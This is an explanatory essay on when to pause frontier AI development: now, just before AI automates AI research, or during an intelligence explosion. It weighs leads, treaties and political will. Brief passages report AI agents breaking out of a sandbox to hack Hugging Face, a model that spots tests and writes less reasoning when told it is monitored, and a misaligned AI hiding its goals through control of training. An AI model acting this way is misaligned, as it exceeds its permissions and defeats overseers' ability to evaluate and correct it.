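# When to pause AI development: now, at the threshold of automated AI research, or during an intelligence explosion

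## The three moments at which AI development could be paused

A pause in AI development is a deliberate halt to increasing the capabilities of frontier AI, the most capable models at the time. Many researchers and campaigners, and some people inside the AI companies, think the world will need a pause at some point, but they disagree about when it should begin. Some would pause as soon as possible, some just before AI systems can do AI research without people, and some only once such systems exist and are rapidly improving one another.

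All of these positions stem from a worry that AI could advance faster than the people responsible for it can respond. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose writers include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes several ways very fast progress could go wrong. Society could have too little time to adapt, for instance if AI helped someone design a virus that spread faster than anyone could make and distribute a vaccine. People could lose control of systems more capable than they are. A state or company with the strongest AI could gain so large an advantage that rivals, courts and legislatures no longer restrained it. Loss of control already has a small precedent. In July 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) a set of hacking tests to complete separately. The agents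 found a way to message one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In March 2023, according to the science magazine Nautilus, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The labs did not stop, and much of the argument since then has been with people who accept that a pause will eventually be necessary, but not yet.

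### What a pause would stop

A company trains a frontier model by running vast amounts of data through many specialised chips. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. Before and during training, researchers run experiments to find better methods, data and code. Once the model exists, the company's staff start using it before customers see it, often in that same research.

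A pause could therefore fall on any of four activities: training more capable models, the research that makes them possible, the company's internal use of them, and public release. If a government blocks only public release, the company can keep training stronger models and using them internally to develop the next ones, where outsiders see even less. If a company delays a training run but continues its research, it may lose very little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the delay.

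Most proposals would leave existing AI services running. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that if AI companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, proposed that factories switch from chips that can train new models to chips that can in practice only run existing ones. Training would stop for perhaps ten years. Fithian's co-author Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that a full ten-year stop would require both the United States and China to take part.

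Stopping training would not stop all progress, because existing models can do AI research. A company that stopped training but left thousands of copies of its best model searching for better training methods would accumulate advances to use once the pause ended. A full pause therefore also stops AI research, whether by people or models, while models already in use continue to answer questions and write software.

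Pacing, or a slowdown, is a weaker measure that lets frontier development continue, but more slowly than it otherwise would. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to align their models (get them to reliably pursue the goals their developers intend) and put safeguards around them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. Some critics object that this falls short of a pause. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who he thinks should stop the car. He first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h, then corrected the figure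 to 85 after Amodei put numbers on the proposal.

### How AI speeds up AI research

Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, and AI systems can now do a large part of this work. The end point of this trend is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI, with little or no human work.

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Better AI systems enlarge a company's research workforce, since the company can run many copies of a model that works faster than its staff and, in time, better. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems. If the gains are big enough, each round takes less time than the one before it. The result is an intelligence explosion, or takeoff, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. This process is also called recursive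 self-improvement.

By the same paper's estimate, once models reach expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, the chips one frontier company already has could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues expect better software to drive the loop at first, because a company can use a better model or a more efficient algorithm almost immediately, while adding new chips takes years of manufacturing and construction.

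Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends partly on diminishing returns, since discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up. Researchers express this balance as a number, *r*, which is roughly how many times the effective AI workforce doubles each time the total research effort spent so far doubles. If *r* is below 1, progress fades even after full automation. If it equals 1, progress holds a constant pace, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At those values, if nothing else slowed it, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

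An intelligence explosion may well face other obstacles. Training runs can take three months or more, some tasks may resist automation, and experiments need computing power. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier training runs grow, but researchers do not yet know whether they do. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible, that AI's contribution is not yet large enough to set one off, and that the newest systems are probably getting close. Although this conclusion is guarded and rests on thin data, it means that a person deciding when to pause cannot safely assume the loop will stall on its own.

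Companies hand AI research over to AI in stages. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish between doing research, reviewing it, and deciding what to study and approve. Companies hand over the first of these first. The tasks that people keep then limit the speed of the whole process, because they are the slowest. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Each further task that a company hands over therefore brings a larger gain than the last, and the commercial case for removing people is strongest when very few remain.

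### Early, threshold and late

An early pause begins as soon as possible, well before AI systems can take over AI research. At the end of 2026, that means now, while people still direct the research. Laboratories would have roughly today's models during the pause.

In a threshold pause, developers would continue until their models could almost do AI research on their own, then stop. During the pause, they would have better AI research assistants than today's, but also more dangerous ones. Pistillo and colleagues warn that once AI research is automated, a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, could use its control over training and testing to pass those goals to its successors and keep anyone from finding out.

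A late pause begins once AI does most AI research or human-level AI exists, possibly during an intelligence explosion. By then, developers might have top-expert-level AI, which matches the best human experts at nearly all desk work, and could use it to work on safety. They would also have to stop AI progress that was already very fast before it produced superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

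The boundaries between these moments are blurred. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum. At one end models make the arithmetic on chips more efficient, which has gone on for years, and at the other they build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding. Someone has to choose where on that spectrum a threshold pause would begin. The moments may also be close together in time. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier companies expect to finish handing over their research to AI between 2027 and 2028, so an early pause and a threshold pause might start only a year or two apart, though the models in existence would be very different by then.

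### The position in December 2026

AI now writes most new code at the leading labs (over 90% of what Anthropic merges, by the company's own count), but people still set the broad direction of research and make the main decisions about training and releasing models. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). Neither had signed the 2023 letter.

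In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Lifland answered a day later that the best course was to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. The American and Chinese governments have so far declined to slow AI through regulation.

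### Why the timing matters

People who agree that a pause will be necessary still have to decide when to pause, because the things that make a pause possible and worthwhile are all scarce.

One of them is a lead, the time by which a developer or country is ahead of the next, which it can use to pause without being overtaken. In Rodriguez's example, if OpenAI stopped for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. If a competitor had AI that could do all of the research, it might make several months' worth of progress in that month, and the gap would keep widening. A lead of a given length therefore allows a shorter solo pause later than it does now. Even now, the pause it allows may not be long enough. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small, and that America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he regards an international agreement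 as probably unavoidable.

Political will is harder to measure. A costly pause that prevents no visible disaster could leave voters and governments unwilling to back another, which is a reason to wait until the danger is greater. But a first pause could equally leave behind inspectors, rules and experience that make a second one easier. Waiting is also risky because governments work slowly. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare any response before an intelligence explosion starts, because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking.

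The timing of a pause also affects how much useful safety work can be done during it. Amodei objected to the 2023 proposal because he thought nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he wrote in his September essay that studying them for alignment was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" by comparison and believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. An advocate of waiting can apply the same reasoning to next year's models. The value of waiting then depends heavily on safety uplift, the factor by which AI help multiplies the output of safety researchers. A two-month pause would yield the equivalent of ten months of unassisted work at an uplift of five, but only 2.4 months at an uplift of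 1.2.

Five questions, then, divide the people who would pause at different times:

- How much do more capable models help safety research?
- Would anyone notice that AI was about to automate AI research, and could they stop development in time?
- Does stopping get harder as economies and armed forces come to depend on AI?
- How dangerous is it to hold very capable models through a pause, when thieves might copy the weights or the models might act against their developers?
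- How long could a pause last, and would an early one use up the chance of a later one?

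## The case for pausing as soon as possible

People who want to pause AI now think that stopping too late would be a far worse mistake than stopping too early. Stopping too early would delay the benefits of better AI by some years, but if the world stops too late, people may lose control of AI for good. Katja Grace, who has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about the technology's risks, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding an excessive stop. She thinks regulators would make errors, but that most of those errors would slow AI by accident, which would do little harm by comparison.

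She also thinks a paused industry would very probably start again, since people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is as good as its builders believe. She compares those who fear a permanent stop to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Critics point to nuclear power, arguing that its regulators were held responsible for accidents but not for the benefits people missed, and so had no reason to let the industry grow. An agency created to hold back AI might behave the same way. But a pause in 2028 would need such an agency too, so this is mostly an argument against pausing at all. It counts somewhat more against an early pause, because people would be left with less useful AI if the pause never ended.

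The campaign group PauseAI follows a rule from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley: when a deadline is uncertain, act as if it were the earliest one possible. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks the deadline is close. He gives early 2028 as a possible median date for superintelligence if nobody slows development, and expects AI to take over much of AI research during 2027. He relies partly on a November 2026 assessment by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. He concludes that in a substantial share of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, the world avoids catastrophe only by pausing or slowing sharply within six to twelve months. His dates could easily be wrong by years, but Russell's rule would still apply because it requires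 only that an early date be a real possibility.

### Grace's answers to four reasons for waiting

In mid-2026 Grace wrote a post about people who tell her that the world should pause AI eventually, but not yet. She had heard four reasons for waiting.

Some people want to wait so that safety researchers will have better AI assistants during the pause. Grace replies that nobody can stop AI development at a chosen moment, because governments and companies would need time to act and models would keep getting more dangerous in the meantime. One reader of her post expected the first round of international talks to fail and the second to produce an agreement that took effect two years later.

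Other readers thought governments could move much faster, and they had a recent example. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts how this forced Anthropic to disable both Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos. The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models, but a government that can cut off access in days could probably tell a handful of American companies to stop training and settle the details afterwards. A pause that included China would take longer, since both sides would have to agree on inspections that neither has yet tried. Grace's answer is therefore much stronger for an international pause than for a purely American one.

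Grace thinks a first pause would make a second more likely, while others fear that pausing now would use up scarce political will. She thinks many people don't support a pause because they assume it is impossible, and that a working example would change their minds. She also doesn't want governments to still be learning how to pause when it matters most. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, welcomed the June order for a similar reason in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*. He thought the government had acted clumsily and from bad motives, but was glad that nobody could call government action unthinkable any longer.

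Sceptics of this argument think the main obstacle is that few people believe AI will soon be dangerous, and that this is changing without a pause. Governments could write the rules and work out how to track chips now, and pause later. Some readers doubted that a first attempt always helps, citing the Covid lockdowns. Lockdowns taught governments a lot, but they left many voters hostile to the next one. An AI pause would disrupt daily life far less, since people could keep using the models they have.

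A related worry is that a pause that seemed needless would turn the public against safety measures. Grace thinks the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless, because people believe nobody can stop technological progress. She expects they would demand more if they saw their institutions stop it once. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. But AI apps have been near the top of the download charts for years, and people who think AI is moving too fast might still object to a pause whose benefits they could not see. One reader gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely. He worried most about a pause that let China catch up and barely lowered the immediate risk, because opponents could cite it as proof that pauses are pointless.

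Finally, some people want to wait because they think today's models are not dangerous. Grace replies that some of them already seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are, and that they are improving very fast. The point when everyone is confident that a model is dangerous will be a bad time to start working out how to stop.

Events since Grace's post have helped her case. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though, according to Rodriguez, the outside testers had told the company that they could not determine whether it was safe. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests proved little. When the testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it began writing much less of it. This supports Grace's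 claim that people cannot reliably measure the danger of the newest models, though it does not show that Astra could cause a catastrophe.

### Dickens on why a later pause would be harder

Michael Dickens's *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026) disputes the assumption, made by many people who prefer to wait, that a pause will be at least as achievable later as it is now. Dickens grants that a pause would be very hard to arrange today, but gives four reasons to expect it to be harder once AI reaches human level.

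- **Money.** Human-level AI would be worth so much that companies and their lobbyists would fight a pause far harder than they would now, when economies depend on AI much less.
- **Enforcement.** An AI that is good enough to speed up safety research can also speed up research into more capable AI, and it would probably help capabilities more. AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to measure, and it is easier to measure whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become safer. If one person in a garage with the latest model could do the work of a team of PhDs, inspectors would struggle to find secret research.
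- **Judgement.** Some developers plan to keep ahead of their rivals and then spend that lead on safety at the last minute. When the time came, they would have to choose between a catastrophe that might not happen and a commercial loss that certainly would. Dickens doubts that anyone could assess the risk fairly under that pressure.
- **Unpredictability.** AI that can replace human workers, costs less than they do and can run in any number of copies would change society enormously. A plan that people make today might not fit the world in which they had to carry it out.

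Dickens admits that waiting could help in one way. The public already dislikes AI and will dislike it more if it starts taking people's jobs, and that anger could create enough political will to outweigh the money. He hopes this happens but does not think it is a reason to put off trying for a pause.

Anthropic's record gives some support to his point about judgement. The company promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), it loosened the pledge in early 2026 and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic explained that policymakers had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety.

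The enforcement problem is probably the most serious of the four, because more political will would not solve it. Mass unemployment might persuade a government to ban AI research, but it would not help the government find a small team working in secret.

### Stopping short of an unknown limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that has long worked on the dangers of advanced AI, wants a much longer stop than most advocates of a pause. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". In October 2026, Soares put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 50 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*.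 He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI but let researchers continue working on specialised systems, such as those for cancer research or self-driving cars.

MIRI's researchers argue for stopping AI development now because nobody can predict the point at which a system will acquire dangerous abilities. They think the only safe course is to stop well before anyone believes that point is near. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, since governments impose strict safeguards on the nuclear industry and others for risks hundreds of times less likely.

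Their treaty would start with a coalition led by the United States and China and aim to include every country. It would limit the size of training runs, which they measure in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model:

- above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train a new model;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring;
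- below 10²² FLOP, there would be no restrictions.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120B. Anyone could download both models in 2025. The treaty would therefore stop developers from training new models on the scale of ones already in wide use, though people could keep using the existing ones. To check compliance, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and allow large groups of them only in facilities that inspectors could watch. The limit outside those facilities would be 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth in 2025.

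Limits on training would not be enough on their own, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and the treaty would hardly restrict it. One discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years' progress. So the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the ban harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

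The ban might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting it once alignment researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems, experts agreed that their methods worked on superintelligence, and governments had strong controls on misuse. They think a five-year ban might lower the risk substantially but might also be too short. They also note that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and governments could abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers.

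Advocates of pausing as soon as possible argue that AI development should stop before AI can automate AI research. As long as no existing model is dangerous, governments only have to control training. Once somebody has trained a model that can do much of the research itself, people can use it to find more efficient training methods and get around limits on chips. Governments would then also have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive. These advocates also reject the hope that AI could solve alignment during a short pause, because an AI capable enough to solve it might also be capable enough to be dangerous.

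This reasoning is an argument against delay, but it also raises a problem for the treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025 and thought it would be sufficient if governments adopted it then. AI already writes most new code at the leading labs, so the time when governments could leave existing models alone may be nearly over. A treaty negotiated in 2027 might already need the controls on use that this draft was meant to avoid.

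Critics also note that MIRI's argument has no natural starting date. Nobody knew where the dangerous point was in 2023 either, and developers have since trained much stronger models without a catastrophe. Amodei similarly complains that nobody could have used a pause well then. These are fair objections to the 2023 proposal, but they offer little reassurance about the next model, especially if AI is about to speed up its own development.

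### Pause first, then negotiate

In December 2026, Lifland and the AI Futures Project called for an immediate pause in which American companies would stop first, as a signal to China, and American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international slowdown deal. This reverses the usual plan for an international pause, which is to reach an agreement and then stop. Lifland names MIRI's draft treaty and the less severe plan in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's own scenario, as possible models for the deal.

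If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence, American companies would resume. They would go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down. The aim would be to prevent anyone from building AI that could end humanity until people knew with high confidence how to build it safely.

Lifland's plan uses up America's lead before anyone knows whether China will agree. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and arms treaties have often taken years. If the talks outlasted the lead, the United States would have to resume with little or none of it left, and would have less room to go slowly during the most dangerous period. The plan therefore depends heavily on China taking the pause as a sign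 of good faith, and nobody can know in advance whether it will. If China did pause in response, though, both countries would have stopped far sooner than if each had waited for the other to sign.

A similar dispute broke out in November over whether a single company should stop on its own. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarises Alexander's case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He argues that without one, it matters a great deal whether the companies building superintelligence take alignment seriously, and that a campaign urging the most careful companies to stop and their most careful employees to quit would make things worse. Mowshowitz replies that people building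 something that might kill everyone need an extremely good reason to continue.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops training more capable models, and perhaps running smaller experiments, and moves the staff to alignment research and products. It invites other companies to join and resumes training if they don't. This limits how much the company loses and answers Alexander's complaint that advocates of stopping have no plan for what to do if others carry on. The company would still lose ground while it waited, and would have to decide how long to give its rivals.

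### A pause now or on an agreed date

Some advocates think a pause now is also simpler and more robust than a promise to pause at the right moment later. Such a promise works only if people recognise that moment, act before it passes and stop anyone from blocking them. An enforceable pause would take weeks or months to put in place, so if people waited for the right moment to start, it could easily come too late. And no future date or level of ability stands out as the obvious point for everybody to stop.

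Critics reply that "pause now" is unclear. It could mean a ban on large training runs, a ban on AI research or a halt to new data centres, and people who support one of these may oppose the others. Companies also could not stop at once, because they would need time to shut down training jobs safely. If they agreed to stop "as soon as possible", each could delay, and outsiders would struggle to tell which were acting in good faith. These critics prefer a fixed date, which would stand out because the companies had named it. For example, Anthropic could publicly promise to stop all frontier training by the end of a particular month if OpenAI made the same promise.

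Announcing a pause several months ahead would give companies a strong incentive to borrow money, hire staff and train the strongest models they could before it started. The pause would then begin with more dangerous models than if nobody had announced it in advance. A few weeks' notice would leave little time for this, and would be close to what advocates of pausing now want.

Others would pause when a particular event occurs, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of ability. Far more people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI than can accept an immediate stop, partly because the first doesn't ask anyone to give up what they are already doing. Anthropic took a similar position in June 2026, calling for a system in which governments and developers would decide together when to slow down. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company acknowledged that training runs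 are much easier to hide than missile silos and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

Irving doubts that a conditional promise is easier to get than an immediate pause. A company that makes such a promise has to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies rarely do. A fixed date avoids much of this difficulty because everyone can see when it has arrived. But a company that promises to stop once AI becomes dangerous would have to judge the danger when it had the most to lose by stopping.

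## The case for pausing just before AI can do AI research on its own

Some people know that a company would find it hard to stop when it had the most to lose, and still think the world should wait until then. They expect any pause to be short, so they want to save it for the moment when it would do the most good, which they place just before AI can do AI research without people. Their argument has four steps:

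1. Until AI can do AI research on its own, people set the pace, and no model is capable enough to take control from them. The catastrophic danger begins afterwards, when a company could go from human-level AI to something far beyond it within months.
2. Safety researchers learn most from models that resemble the dangerous ones, and the most capable models give them the most help. Models just short of the threshold are best on both counts.
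3. Every month of a pause costs something. People go without better AI, rivals catch up and voters lose patience, so no pause can last very long.
4. If the world can afford only a short pause, it should begin immediately before the danger does.

*Continuous doesn't mean slow*, by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, supports the first step. It estimates that once a lab's AI could fully replace its employees, the lab could multiply its workforce by 100,000 and might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Later figures from Chan and colleagues suggest a multiple closer to 1,000, which would still be an enormous change for one company to go through in a few months.

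Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself on this subject, puts rough numbers on the third step in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If safe superintelligence could prevent those deaths, each year of delay would give a person alive today roughly that chance of dying before it arrived. Civilisation also faces a yearly risk from threats such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which Carlsmith sets at 0.1 per cent. Another year's pause is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

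By this reasoning, the best time to pause is when a year of safety work would lower the risk most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by counting only the interests of people alive now. Carlsmith reports that Bostrom would accept a slowdown of a few years at most, beginning once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

### Piper's post and the conditional pause

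*Is it time for a pause?* (Piper, 2023) appeared on the blog Planned Obsolescence shortly after the open letter of March 2023. Piper wrote that the most important thing was to stop when the next model would be "powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely", and then to take as long as necessary to work on alignment with the help of existing models. She valued an earlier pause mainly as practice for that harder one.

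But Piper also wanted to slow AI development immediately, and to slow it further later. Ideally, she wrote, developers would make models slightly bigger, stop to test them and think, and then repeat this up to the most powerful systems.

Her doubts were about the letter's details. OpenAI was probably the only company that could have trained anything stronger than GPT-4 within six months, so the pause would have held back only OpenAI while others rushed to catch up. OpenAI might then have responded with an even larger training run. She also feared that people would think the pause meaningless if the labs went straight back to work afterwards. She preferred outside audits of every new generation of models.

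Piper also called 2023 "an obvious golden age for alignment work", because researchers finally had models strong enough to study. Amodei now thinks the models of that time were too primitive for researchers to learn much from them. If he is right, better models are better test subjects, as the second step claims. But the same could be said of every new generation, so the decision about when to pause has to rest on the first step, the claim about where catastrophic danger begins.

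In the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI Pause Debate* of September 2023, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab argued for a conditional pause. Regulators would run standard tests on each new model. If a model became too risky, its developer would have to stop until it could show that the danger would not arise. One possible test was whether a model could copy itself and keep running without help. The developer might have to pause once its model could do 80 per cent of the necessary tasks with 80 per cent reliability.

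The researcher thought this better than a ban on everything stronger than GPT-4. Safety researchers would have stronger models to work with, and society would learn about misuse from how people actually used AI. The rule would also win wider support and be easier to introduce. The researcher was less sure that alignment researchers would get more time in total, but reasoned that people would become more willing to pause as evidence of danger accumulated, so the pause would probably last longer. Dickens expects the opposite, because human-level AI would be worth so much money. If the researcher is right, waiting makes a pause both longer and more useful, and the third step matters much less.

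The researcher admitted that the simpler rule was easier to explain, harder for companies to game and less likely to come too late. Another participant objected that governments take years to negotiate treaties, so a pause planned for two years later was already behind schedule. The researcher replied that this was why governments should start work on the conditional pause immediately. They largely agreed about when to prepare, and disagreed mostly about whether to ban very large models in the meantime.

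A conditional pause of this kind differs slightly from a threshold pause. An AI might learn to copy itself before or after it learned to do AI research. The researcher also wanted to test models after training them, whereas Piper would pause before anyone trained the dangerous one. This difference matters most at the threshold, because by the time a test showed that a model could automate AI research, that model would already exist.

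### Saving a lead for the end

In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called this general strategy a surgical pause. In his example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for just under two years to do as much safety work as possible without losing the race. A single leading lab could do the same on a smaller scale, without help from governments or competitors. Alexander noted that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had promised something like this, with "varying levels of believability".

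The same reasoning led some people to oppose the 2023 letter. According to a summary by a reader of Piper's post, Matthew Barnett argued that the world can delay AI only so much, and might do better to save the delay until systems are closer to being seriously dangerous. He also thought that one company with a clear lead was safer than several close together, because the leader would have room to slow down when it mattered. In his view, a six-month ban in 2023 would have reduced OpenAI's lead for little benefit.

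Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and must decide when to use that lead to pause. AI currently multiplies the output of its safety researchers by 1.2, so stopping now would give it the equivalent of 7.2 months of unassisted safety work before the rival catches up. The two companies would then approach the threshold together, and neither could stop there without letting the other get ahead.

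If the company instead keeps its lead until the threshold, and AI by then triples the speed of safety work, the same six months would yield 18 months of work at today's pace. But better AI would help the rival too. If the rival were moving three times as fast as it is now, it would close the gap in two months, and the leader would get six months of work done, the same as if it had stopped at the beginning.

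| When the leader stops | Time until the rival catches up | Safety uplift | Safety work, in unassisted months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 months | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| At the threshold, with the rival at today's pace | 6 months | 3 | 18 |
| At the threshold, with the rival three times as fast | 2 months | 3 | 6 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that waiting helps only if AI speeds up safety work clearly more than it speeds up the rival. Dickens expects AI to help capabilities research more than safety research. The last row is pessimistic, though, because a rival that is behind would have weaker AI and would speed up later than the leader.

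The table also treats every month of safety work as equally valuable, which advocates of waiting would dispute. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a 2026 post by a co-author of the AI 2040 scenario, imagines a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, after which researchers would have had to discard most of what they had learned. Five years with the right models could therefore reduce the risk far more than ten years with weak ones. The post also warns that pausing too early can leave the world worse off, because it uses up political will and lead time while more computing power accumulates.

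However, the post's estimates are less discouraging about crude slowdowns. It puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50 per cent with a ten-year slowdown that relied only on strict limits on computing power, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that even a crude slowdown would be much better than none.

How much a company could achieve by saving its lead depends on how long the lead is. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sets out plans for different amounts of political will. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years of careful work, and help from the American government might allow one to three. Without either, a willing company would have only its own lead of two to nine months to work on preventing misalignment before it quickly handed the work over to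 AI. Carlsmith, who calls using a lead this way "burning" it, also notes that if everyone is racing, even to build a lead they mean to use for safety, the winner's lead may be very small.

### Danger before the threshold

Critics of the first step say that AI could do great harm before it can do AI research. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 post about pauses and company safety policies, pointed out that if thieves stole a model's weights, others could later make the model more dangerous, so training models even slightly bigger than the best of that time added to the risk. The post still expressed hesitation about calling for an immediate pause, because it might cover only some countries and send researchers to others.

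Carlsmith gives a related reason to pause earlier. AI may reduce the difficulty of building biological weapons faster than defences improve. If so, the world would be more dangerous during a pause that began with more capable models in circulation.

Models might also start acting against their developers before they can speed up research much. In an online exchange in 2025, one person argued that the evidence had mostly ruled this out, because AI was improving at programming and mathematics faster than it was becoming misaligned or good at sabotage. Another thought it was still the most likely outcome, and that the harmlessness of existing models was little evidence of how a model would behave once it could double the speed of safety research. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives the second view some support, since those agents could not yet run AI research on their own. They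 did not cause a catastrophe, though, so the first step may still be right about the worst dangers.

### How far before the edge

For a developer trying to pause at the last safe moment, stopping too late is far worse than stopping too early. Suppose the leader in the example stops three months before the threshold, when AI multiplies safety work by 2.7 instead of three. If its rival is still moving at today's pace, the leader gets 16.2 months of safety work instead of 18. If the leader stops three months too late, it may already have set off an intelligence explosion. A careful developer would therefore leave a margin of safety, and the less certain it was about where the threshold lay, the wider that margin would have to be.

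People disagree about what the threshold is. If Piper's phrase about making humans obsolete covers physical work, AI might reach that point well after it had automated AI research. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Piper's former co-author Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate a still more demanding standard, AI that could survive and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks such AI is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never exist.

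In one online discussion, people who thought a pause would eventually be needed disagreed widely about how early to start it. One doubted that anyone should wait until "the last possible second", but was undecided between pausing immediately, pausing when the first human-level AI existed but before it could improve itself, and pausing two to six months before that. The commenter guessed that governments and companies would need about three years to prepare, so preparations had to begin long before the pause.

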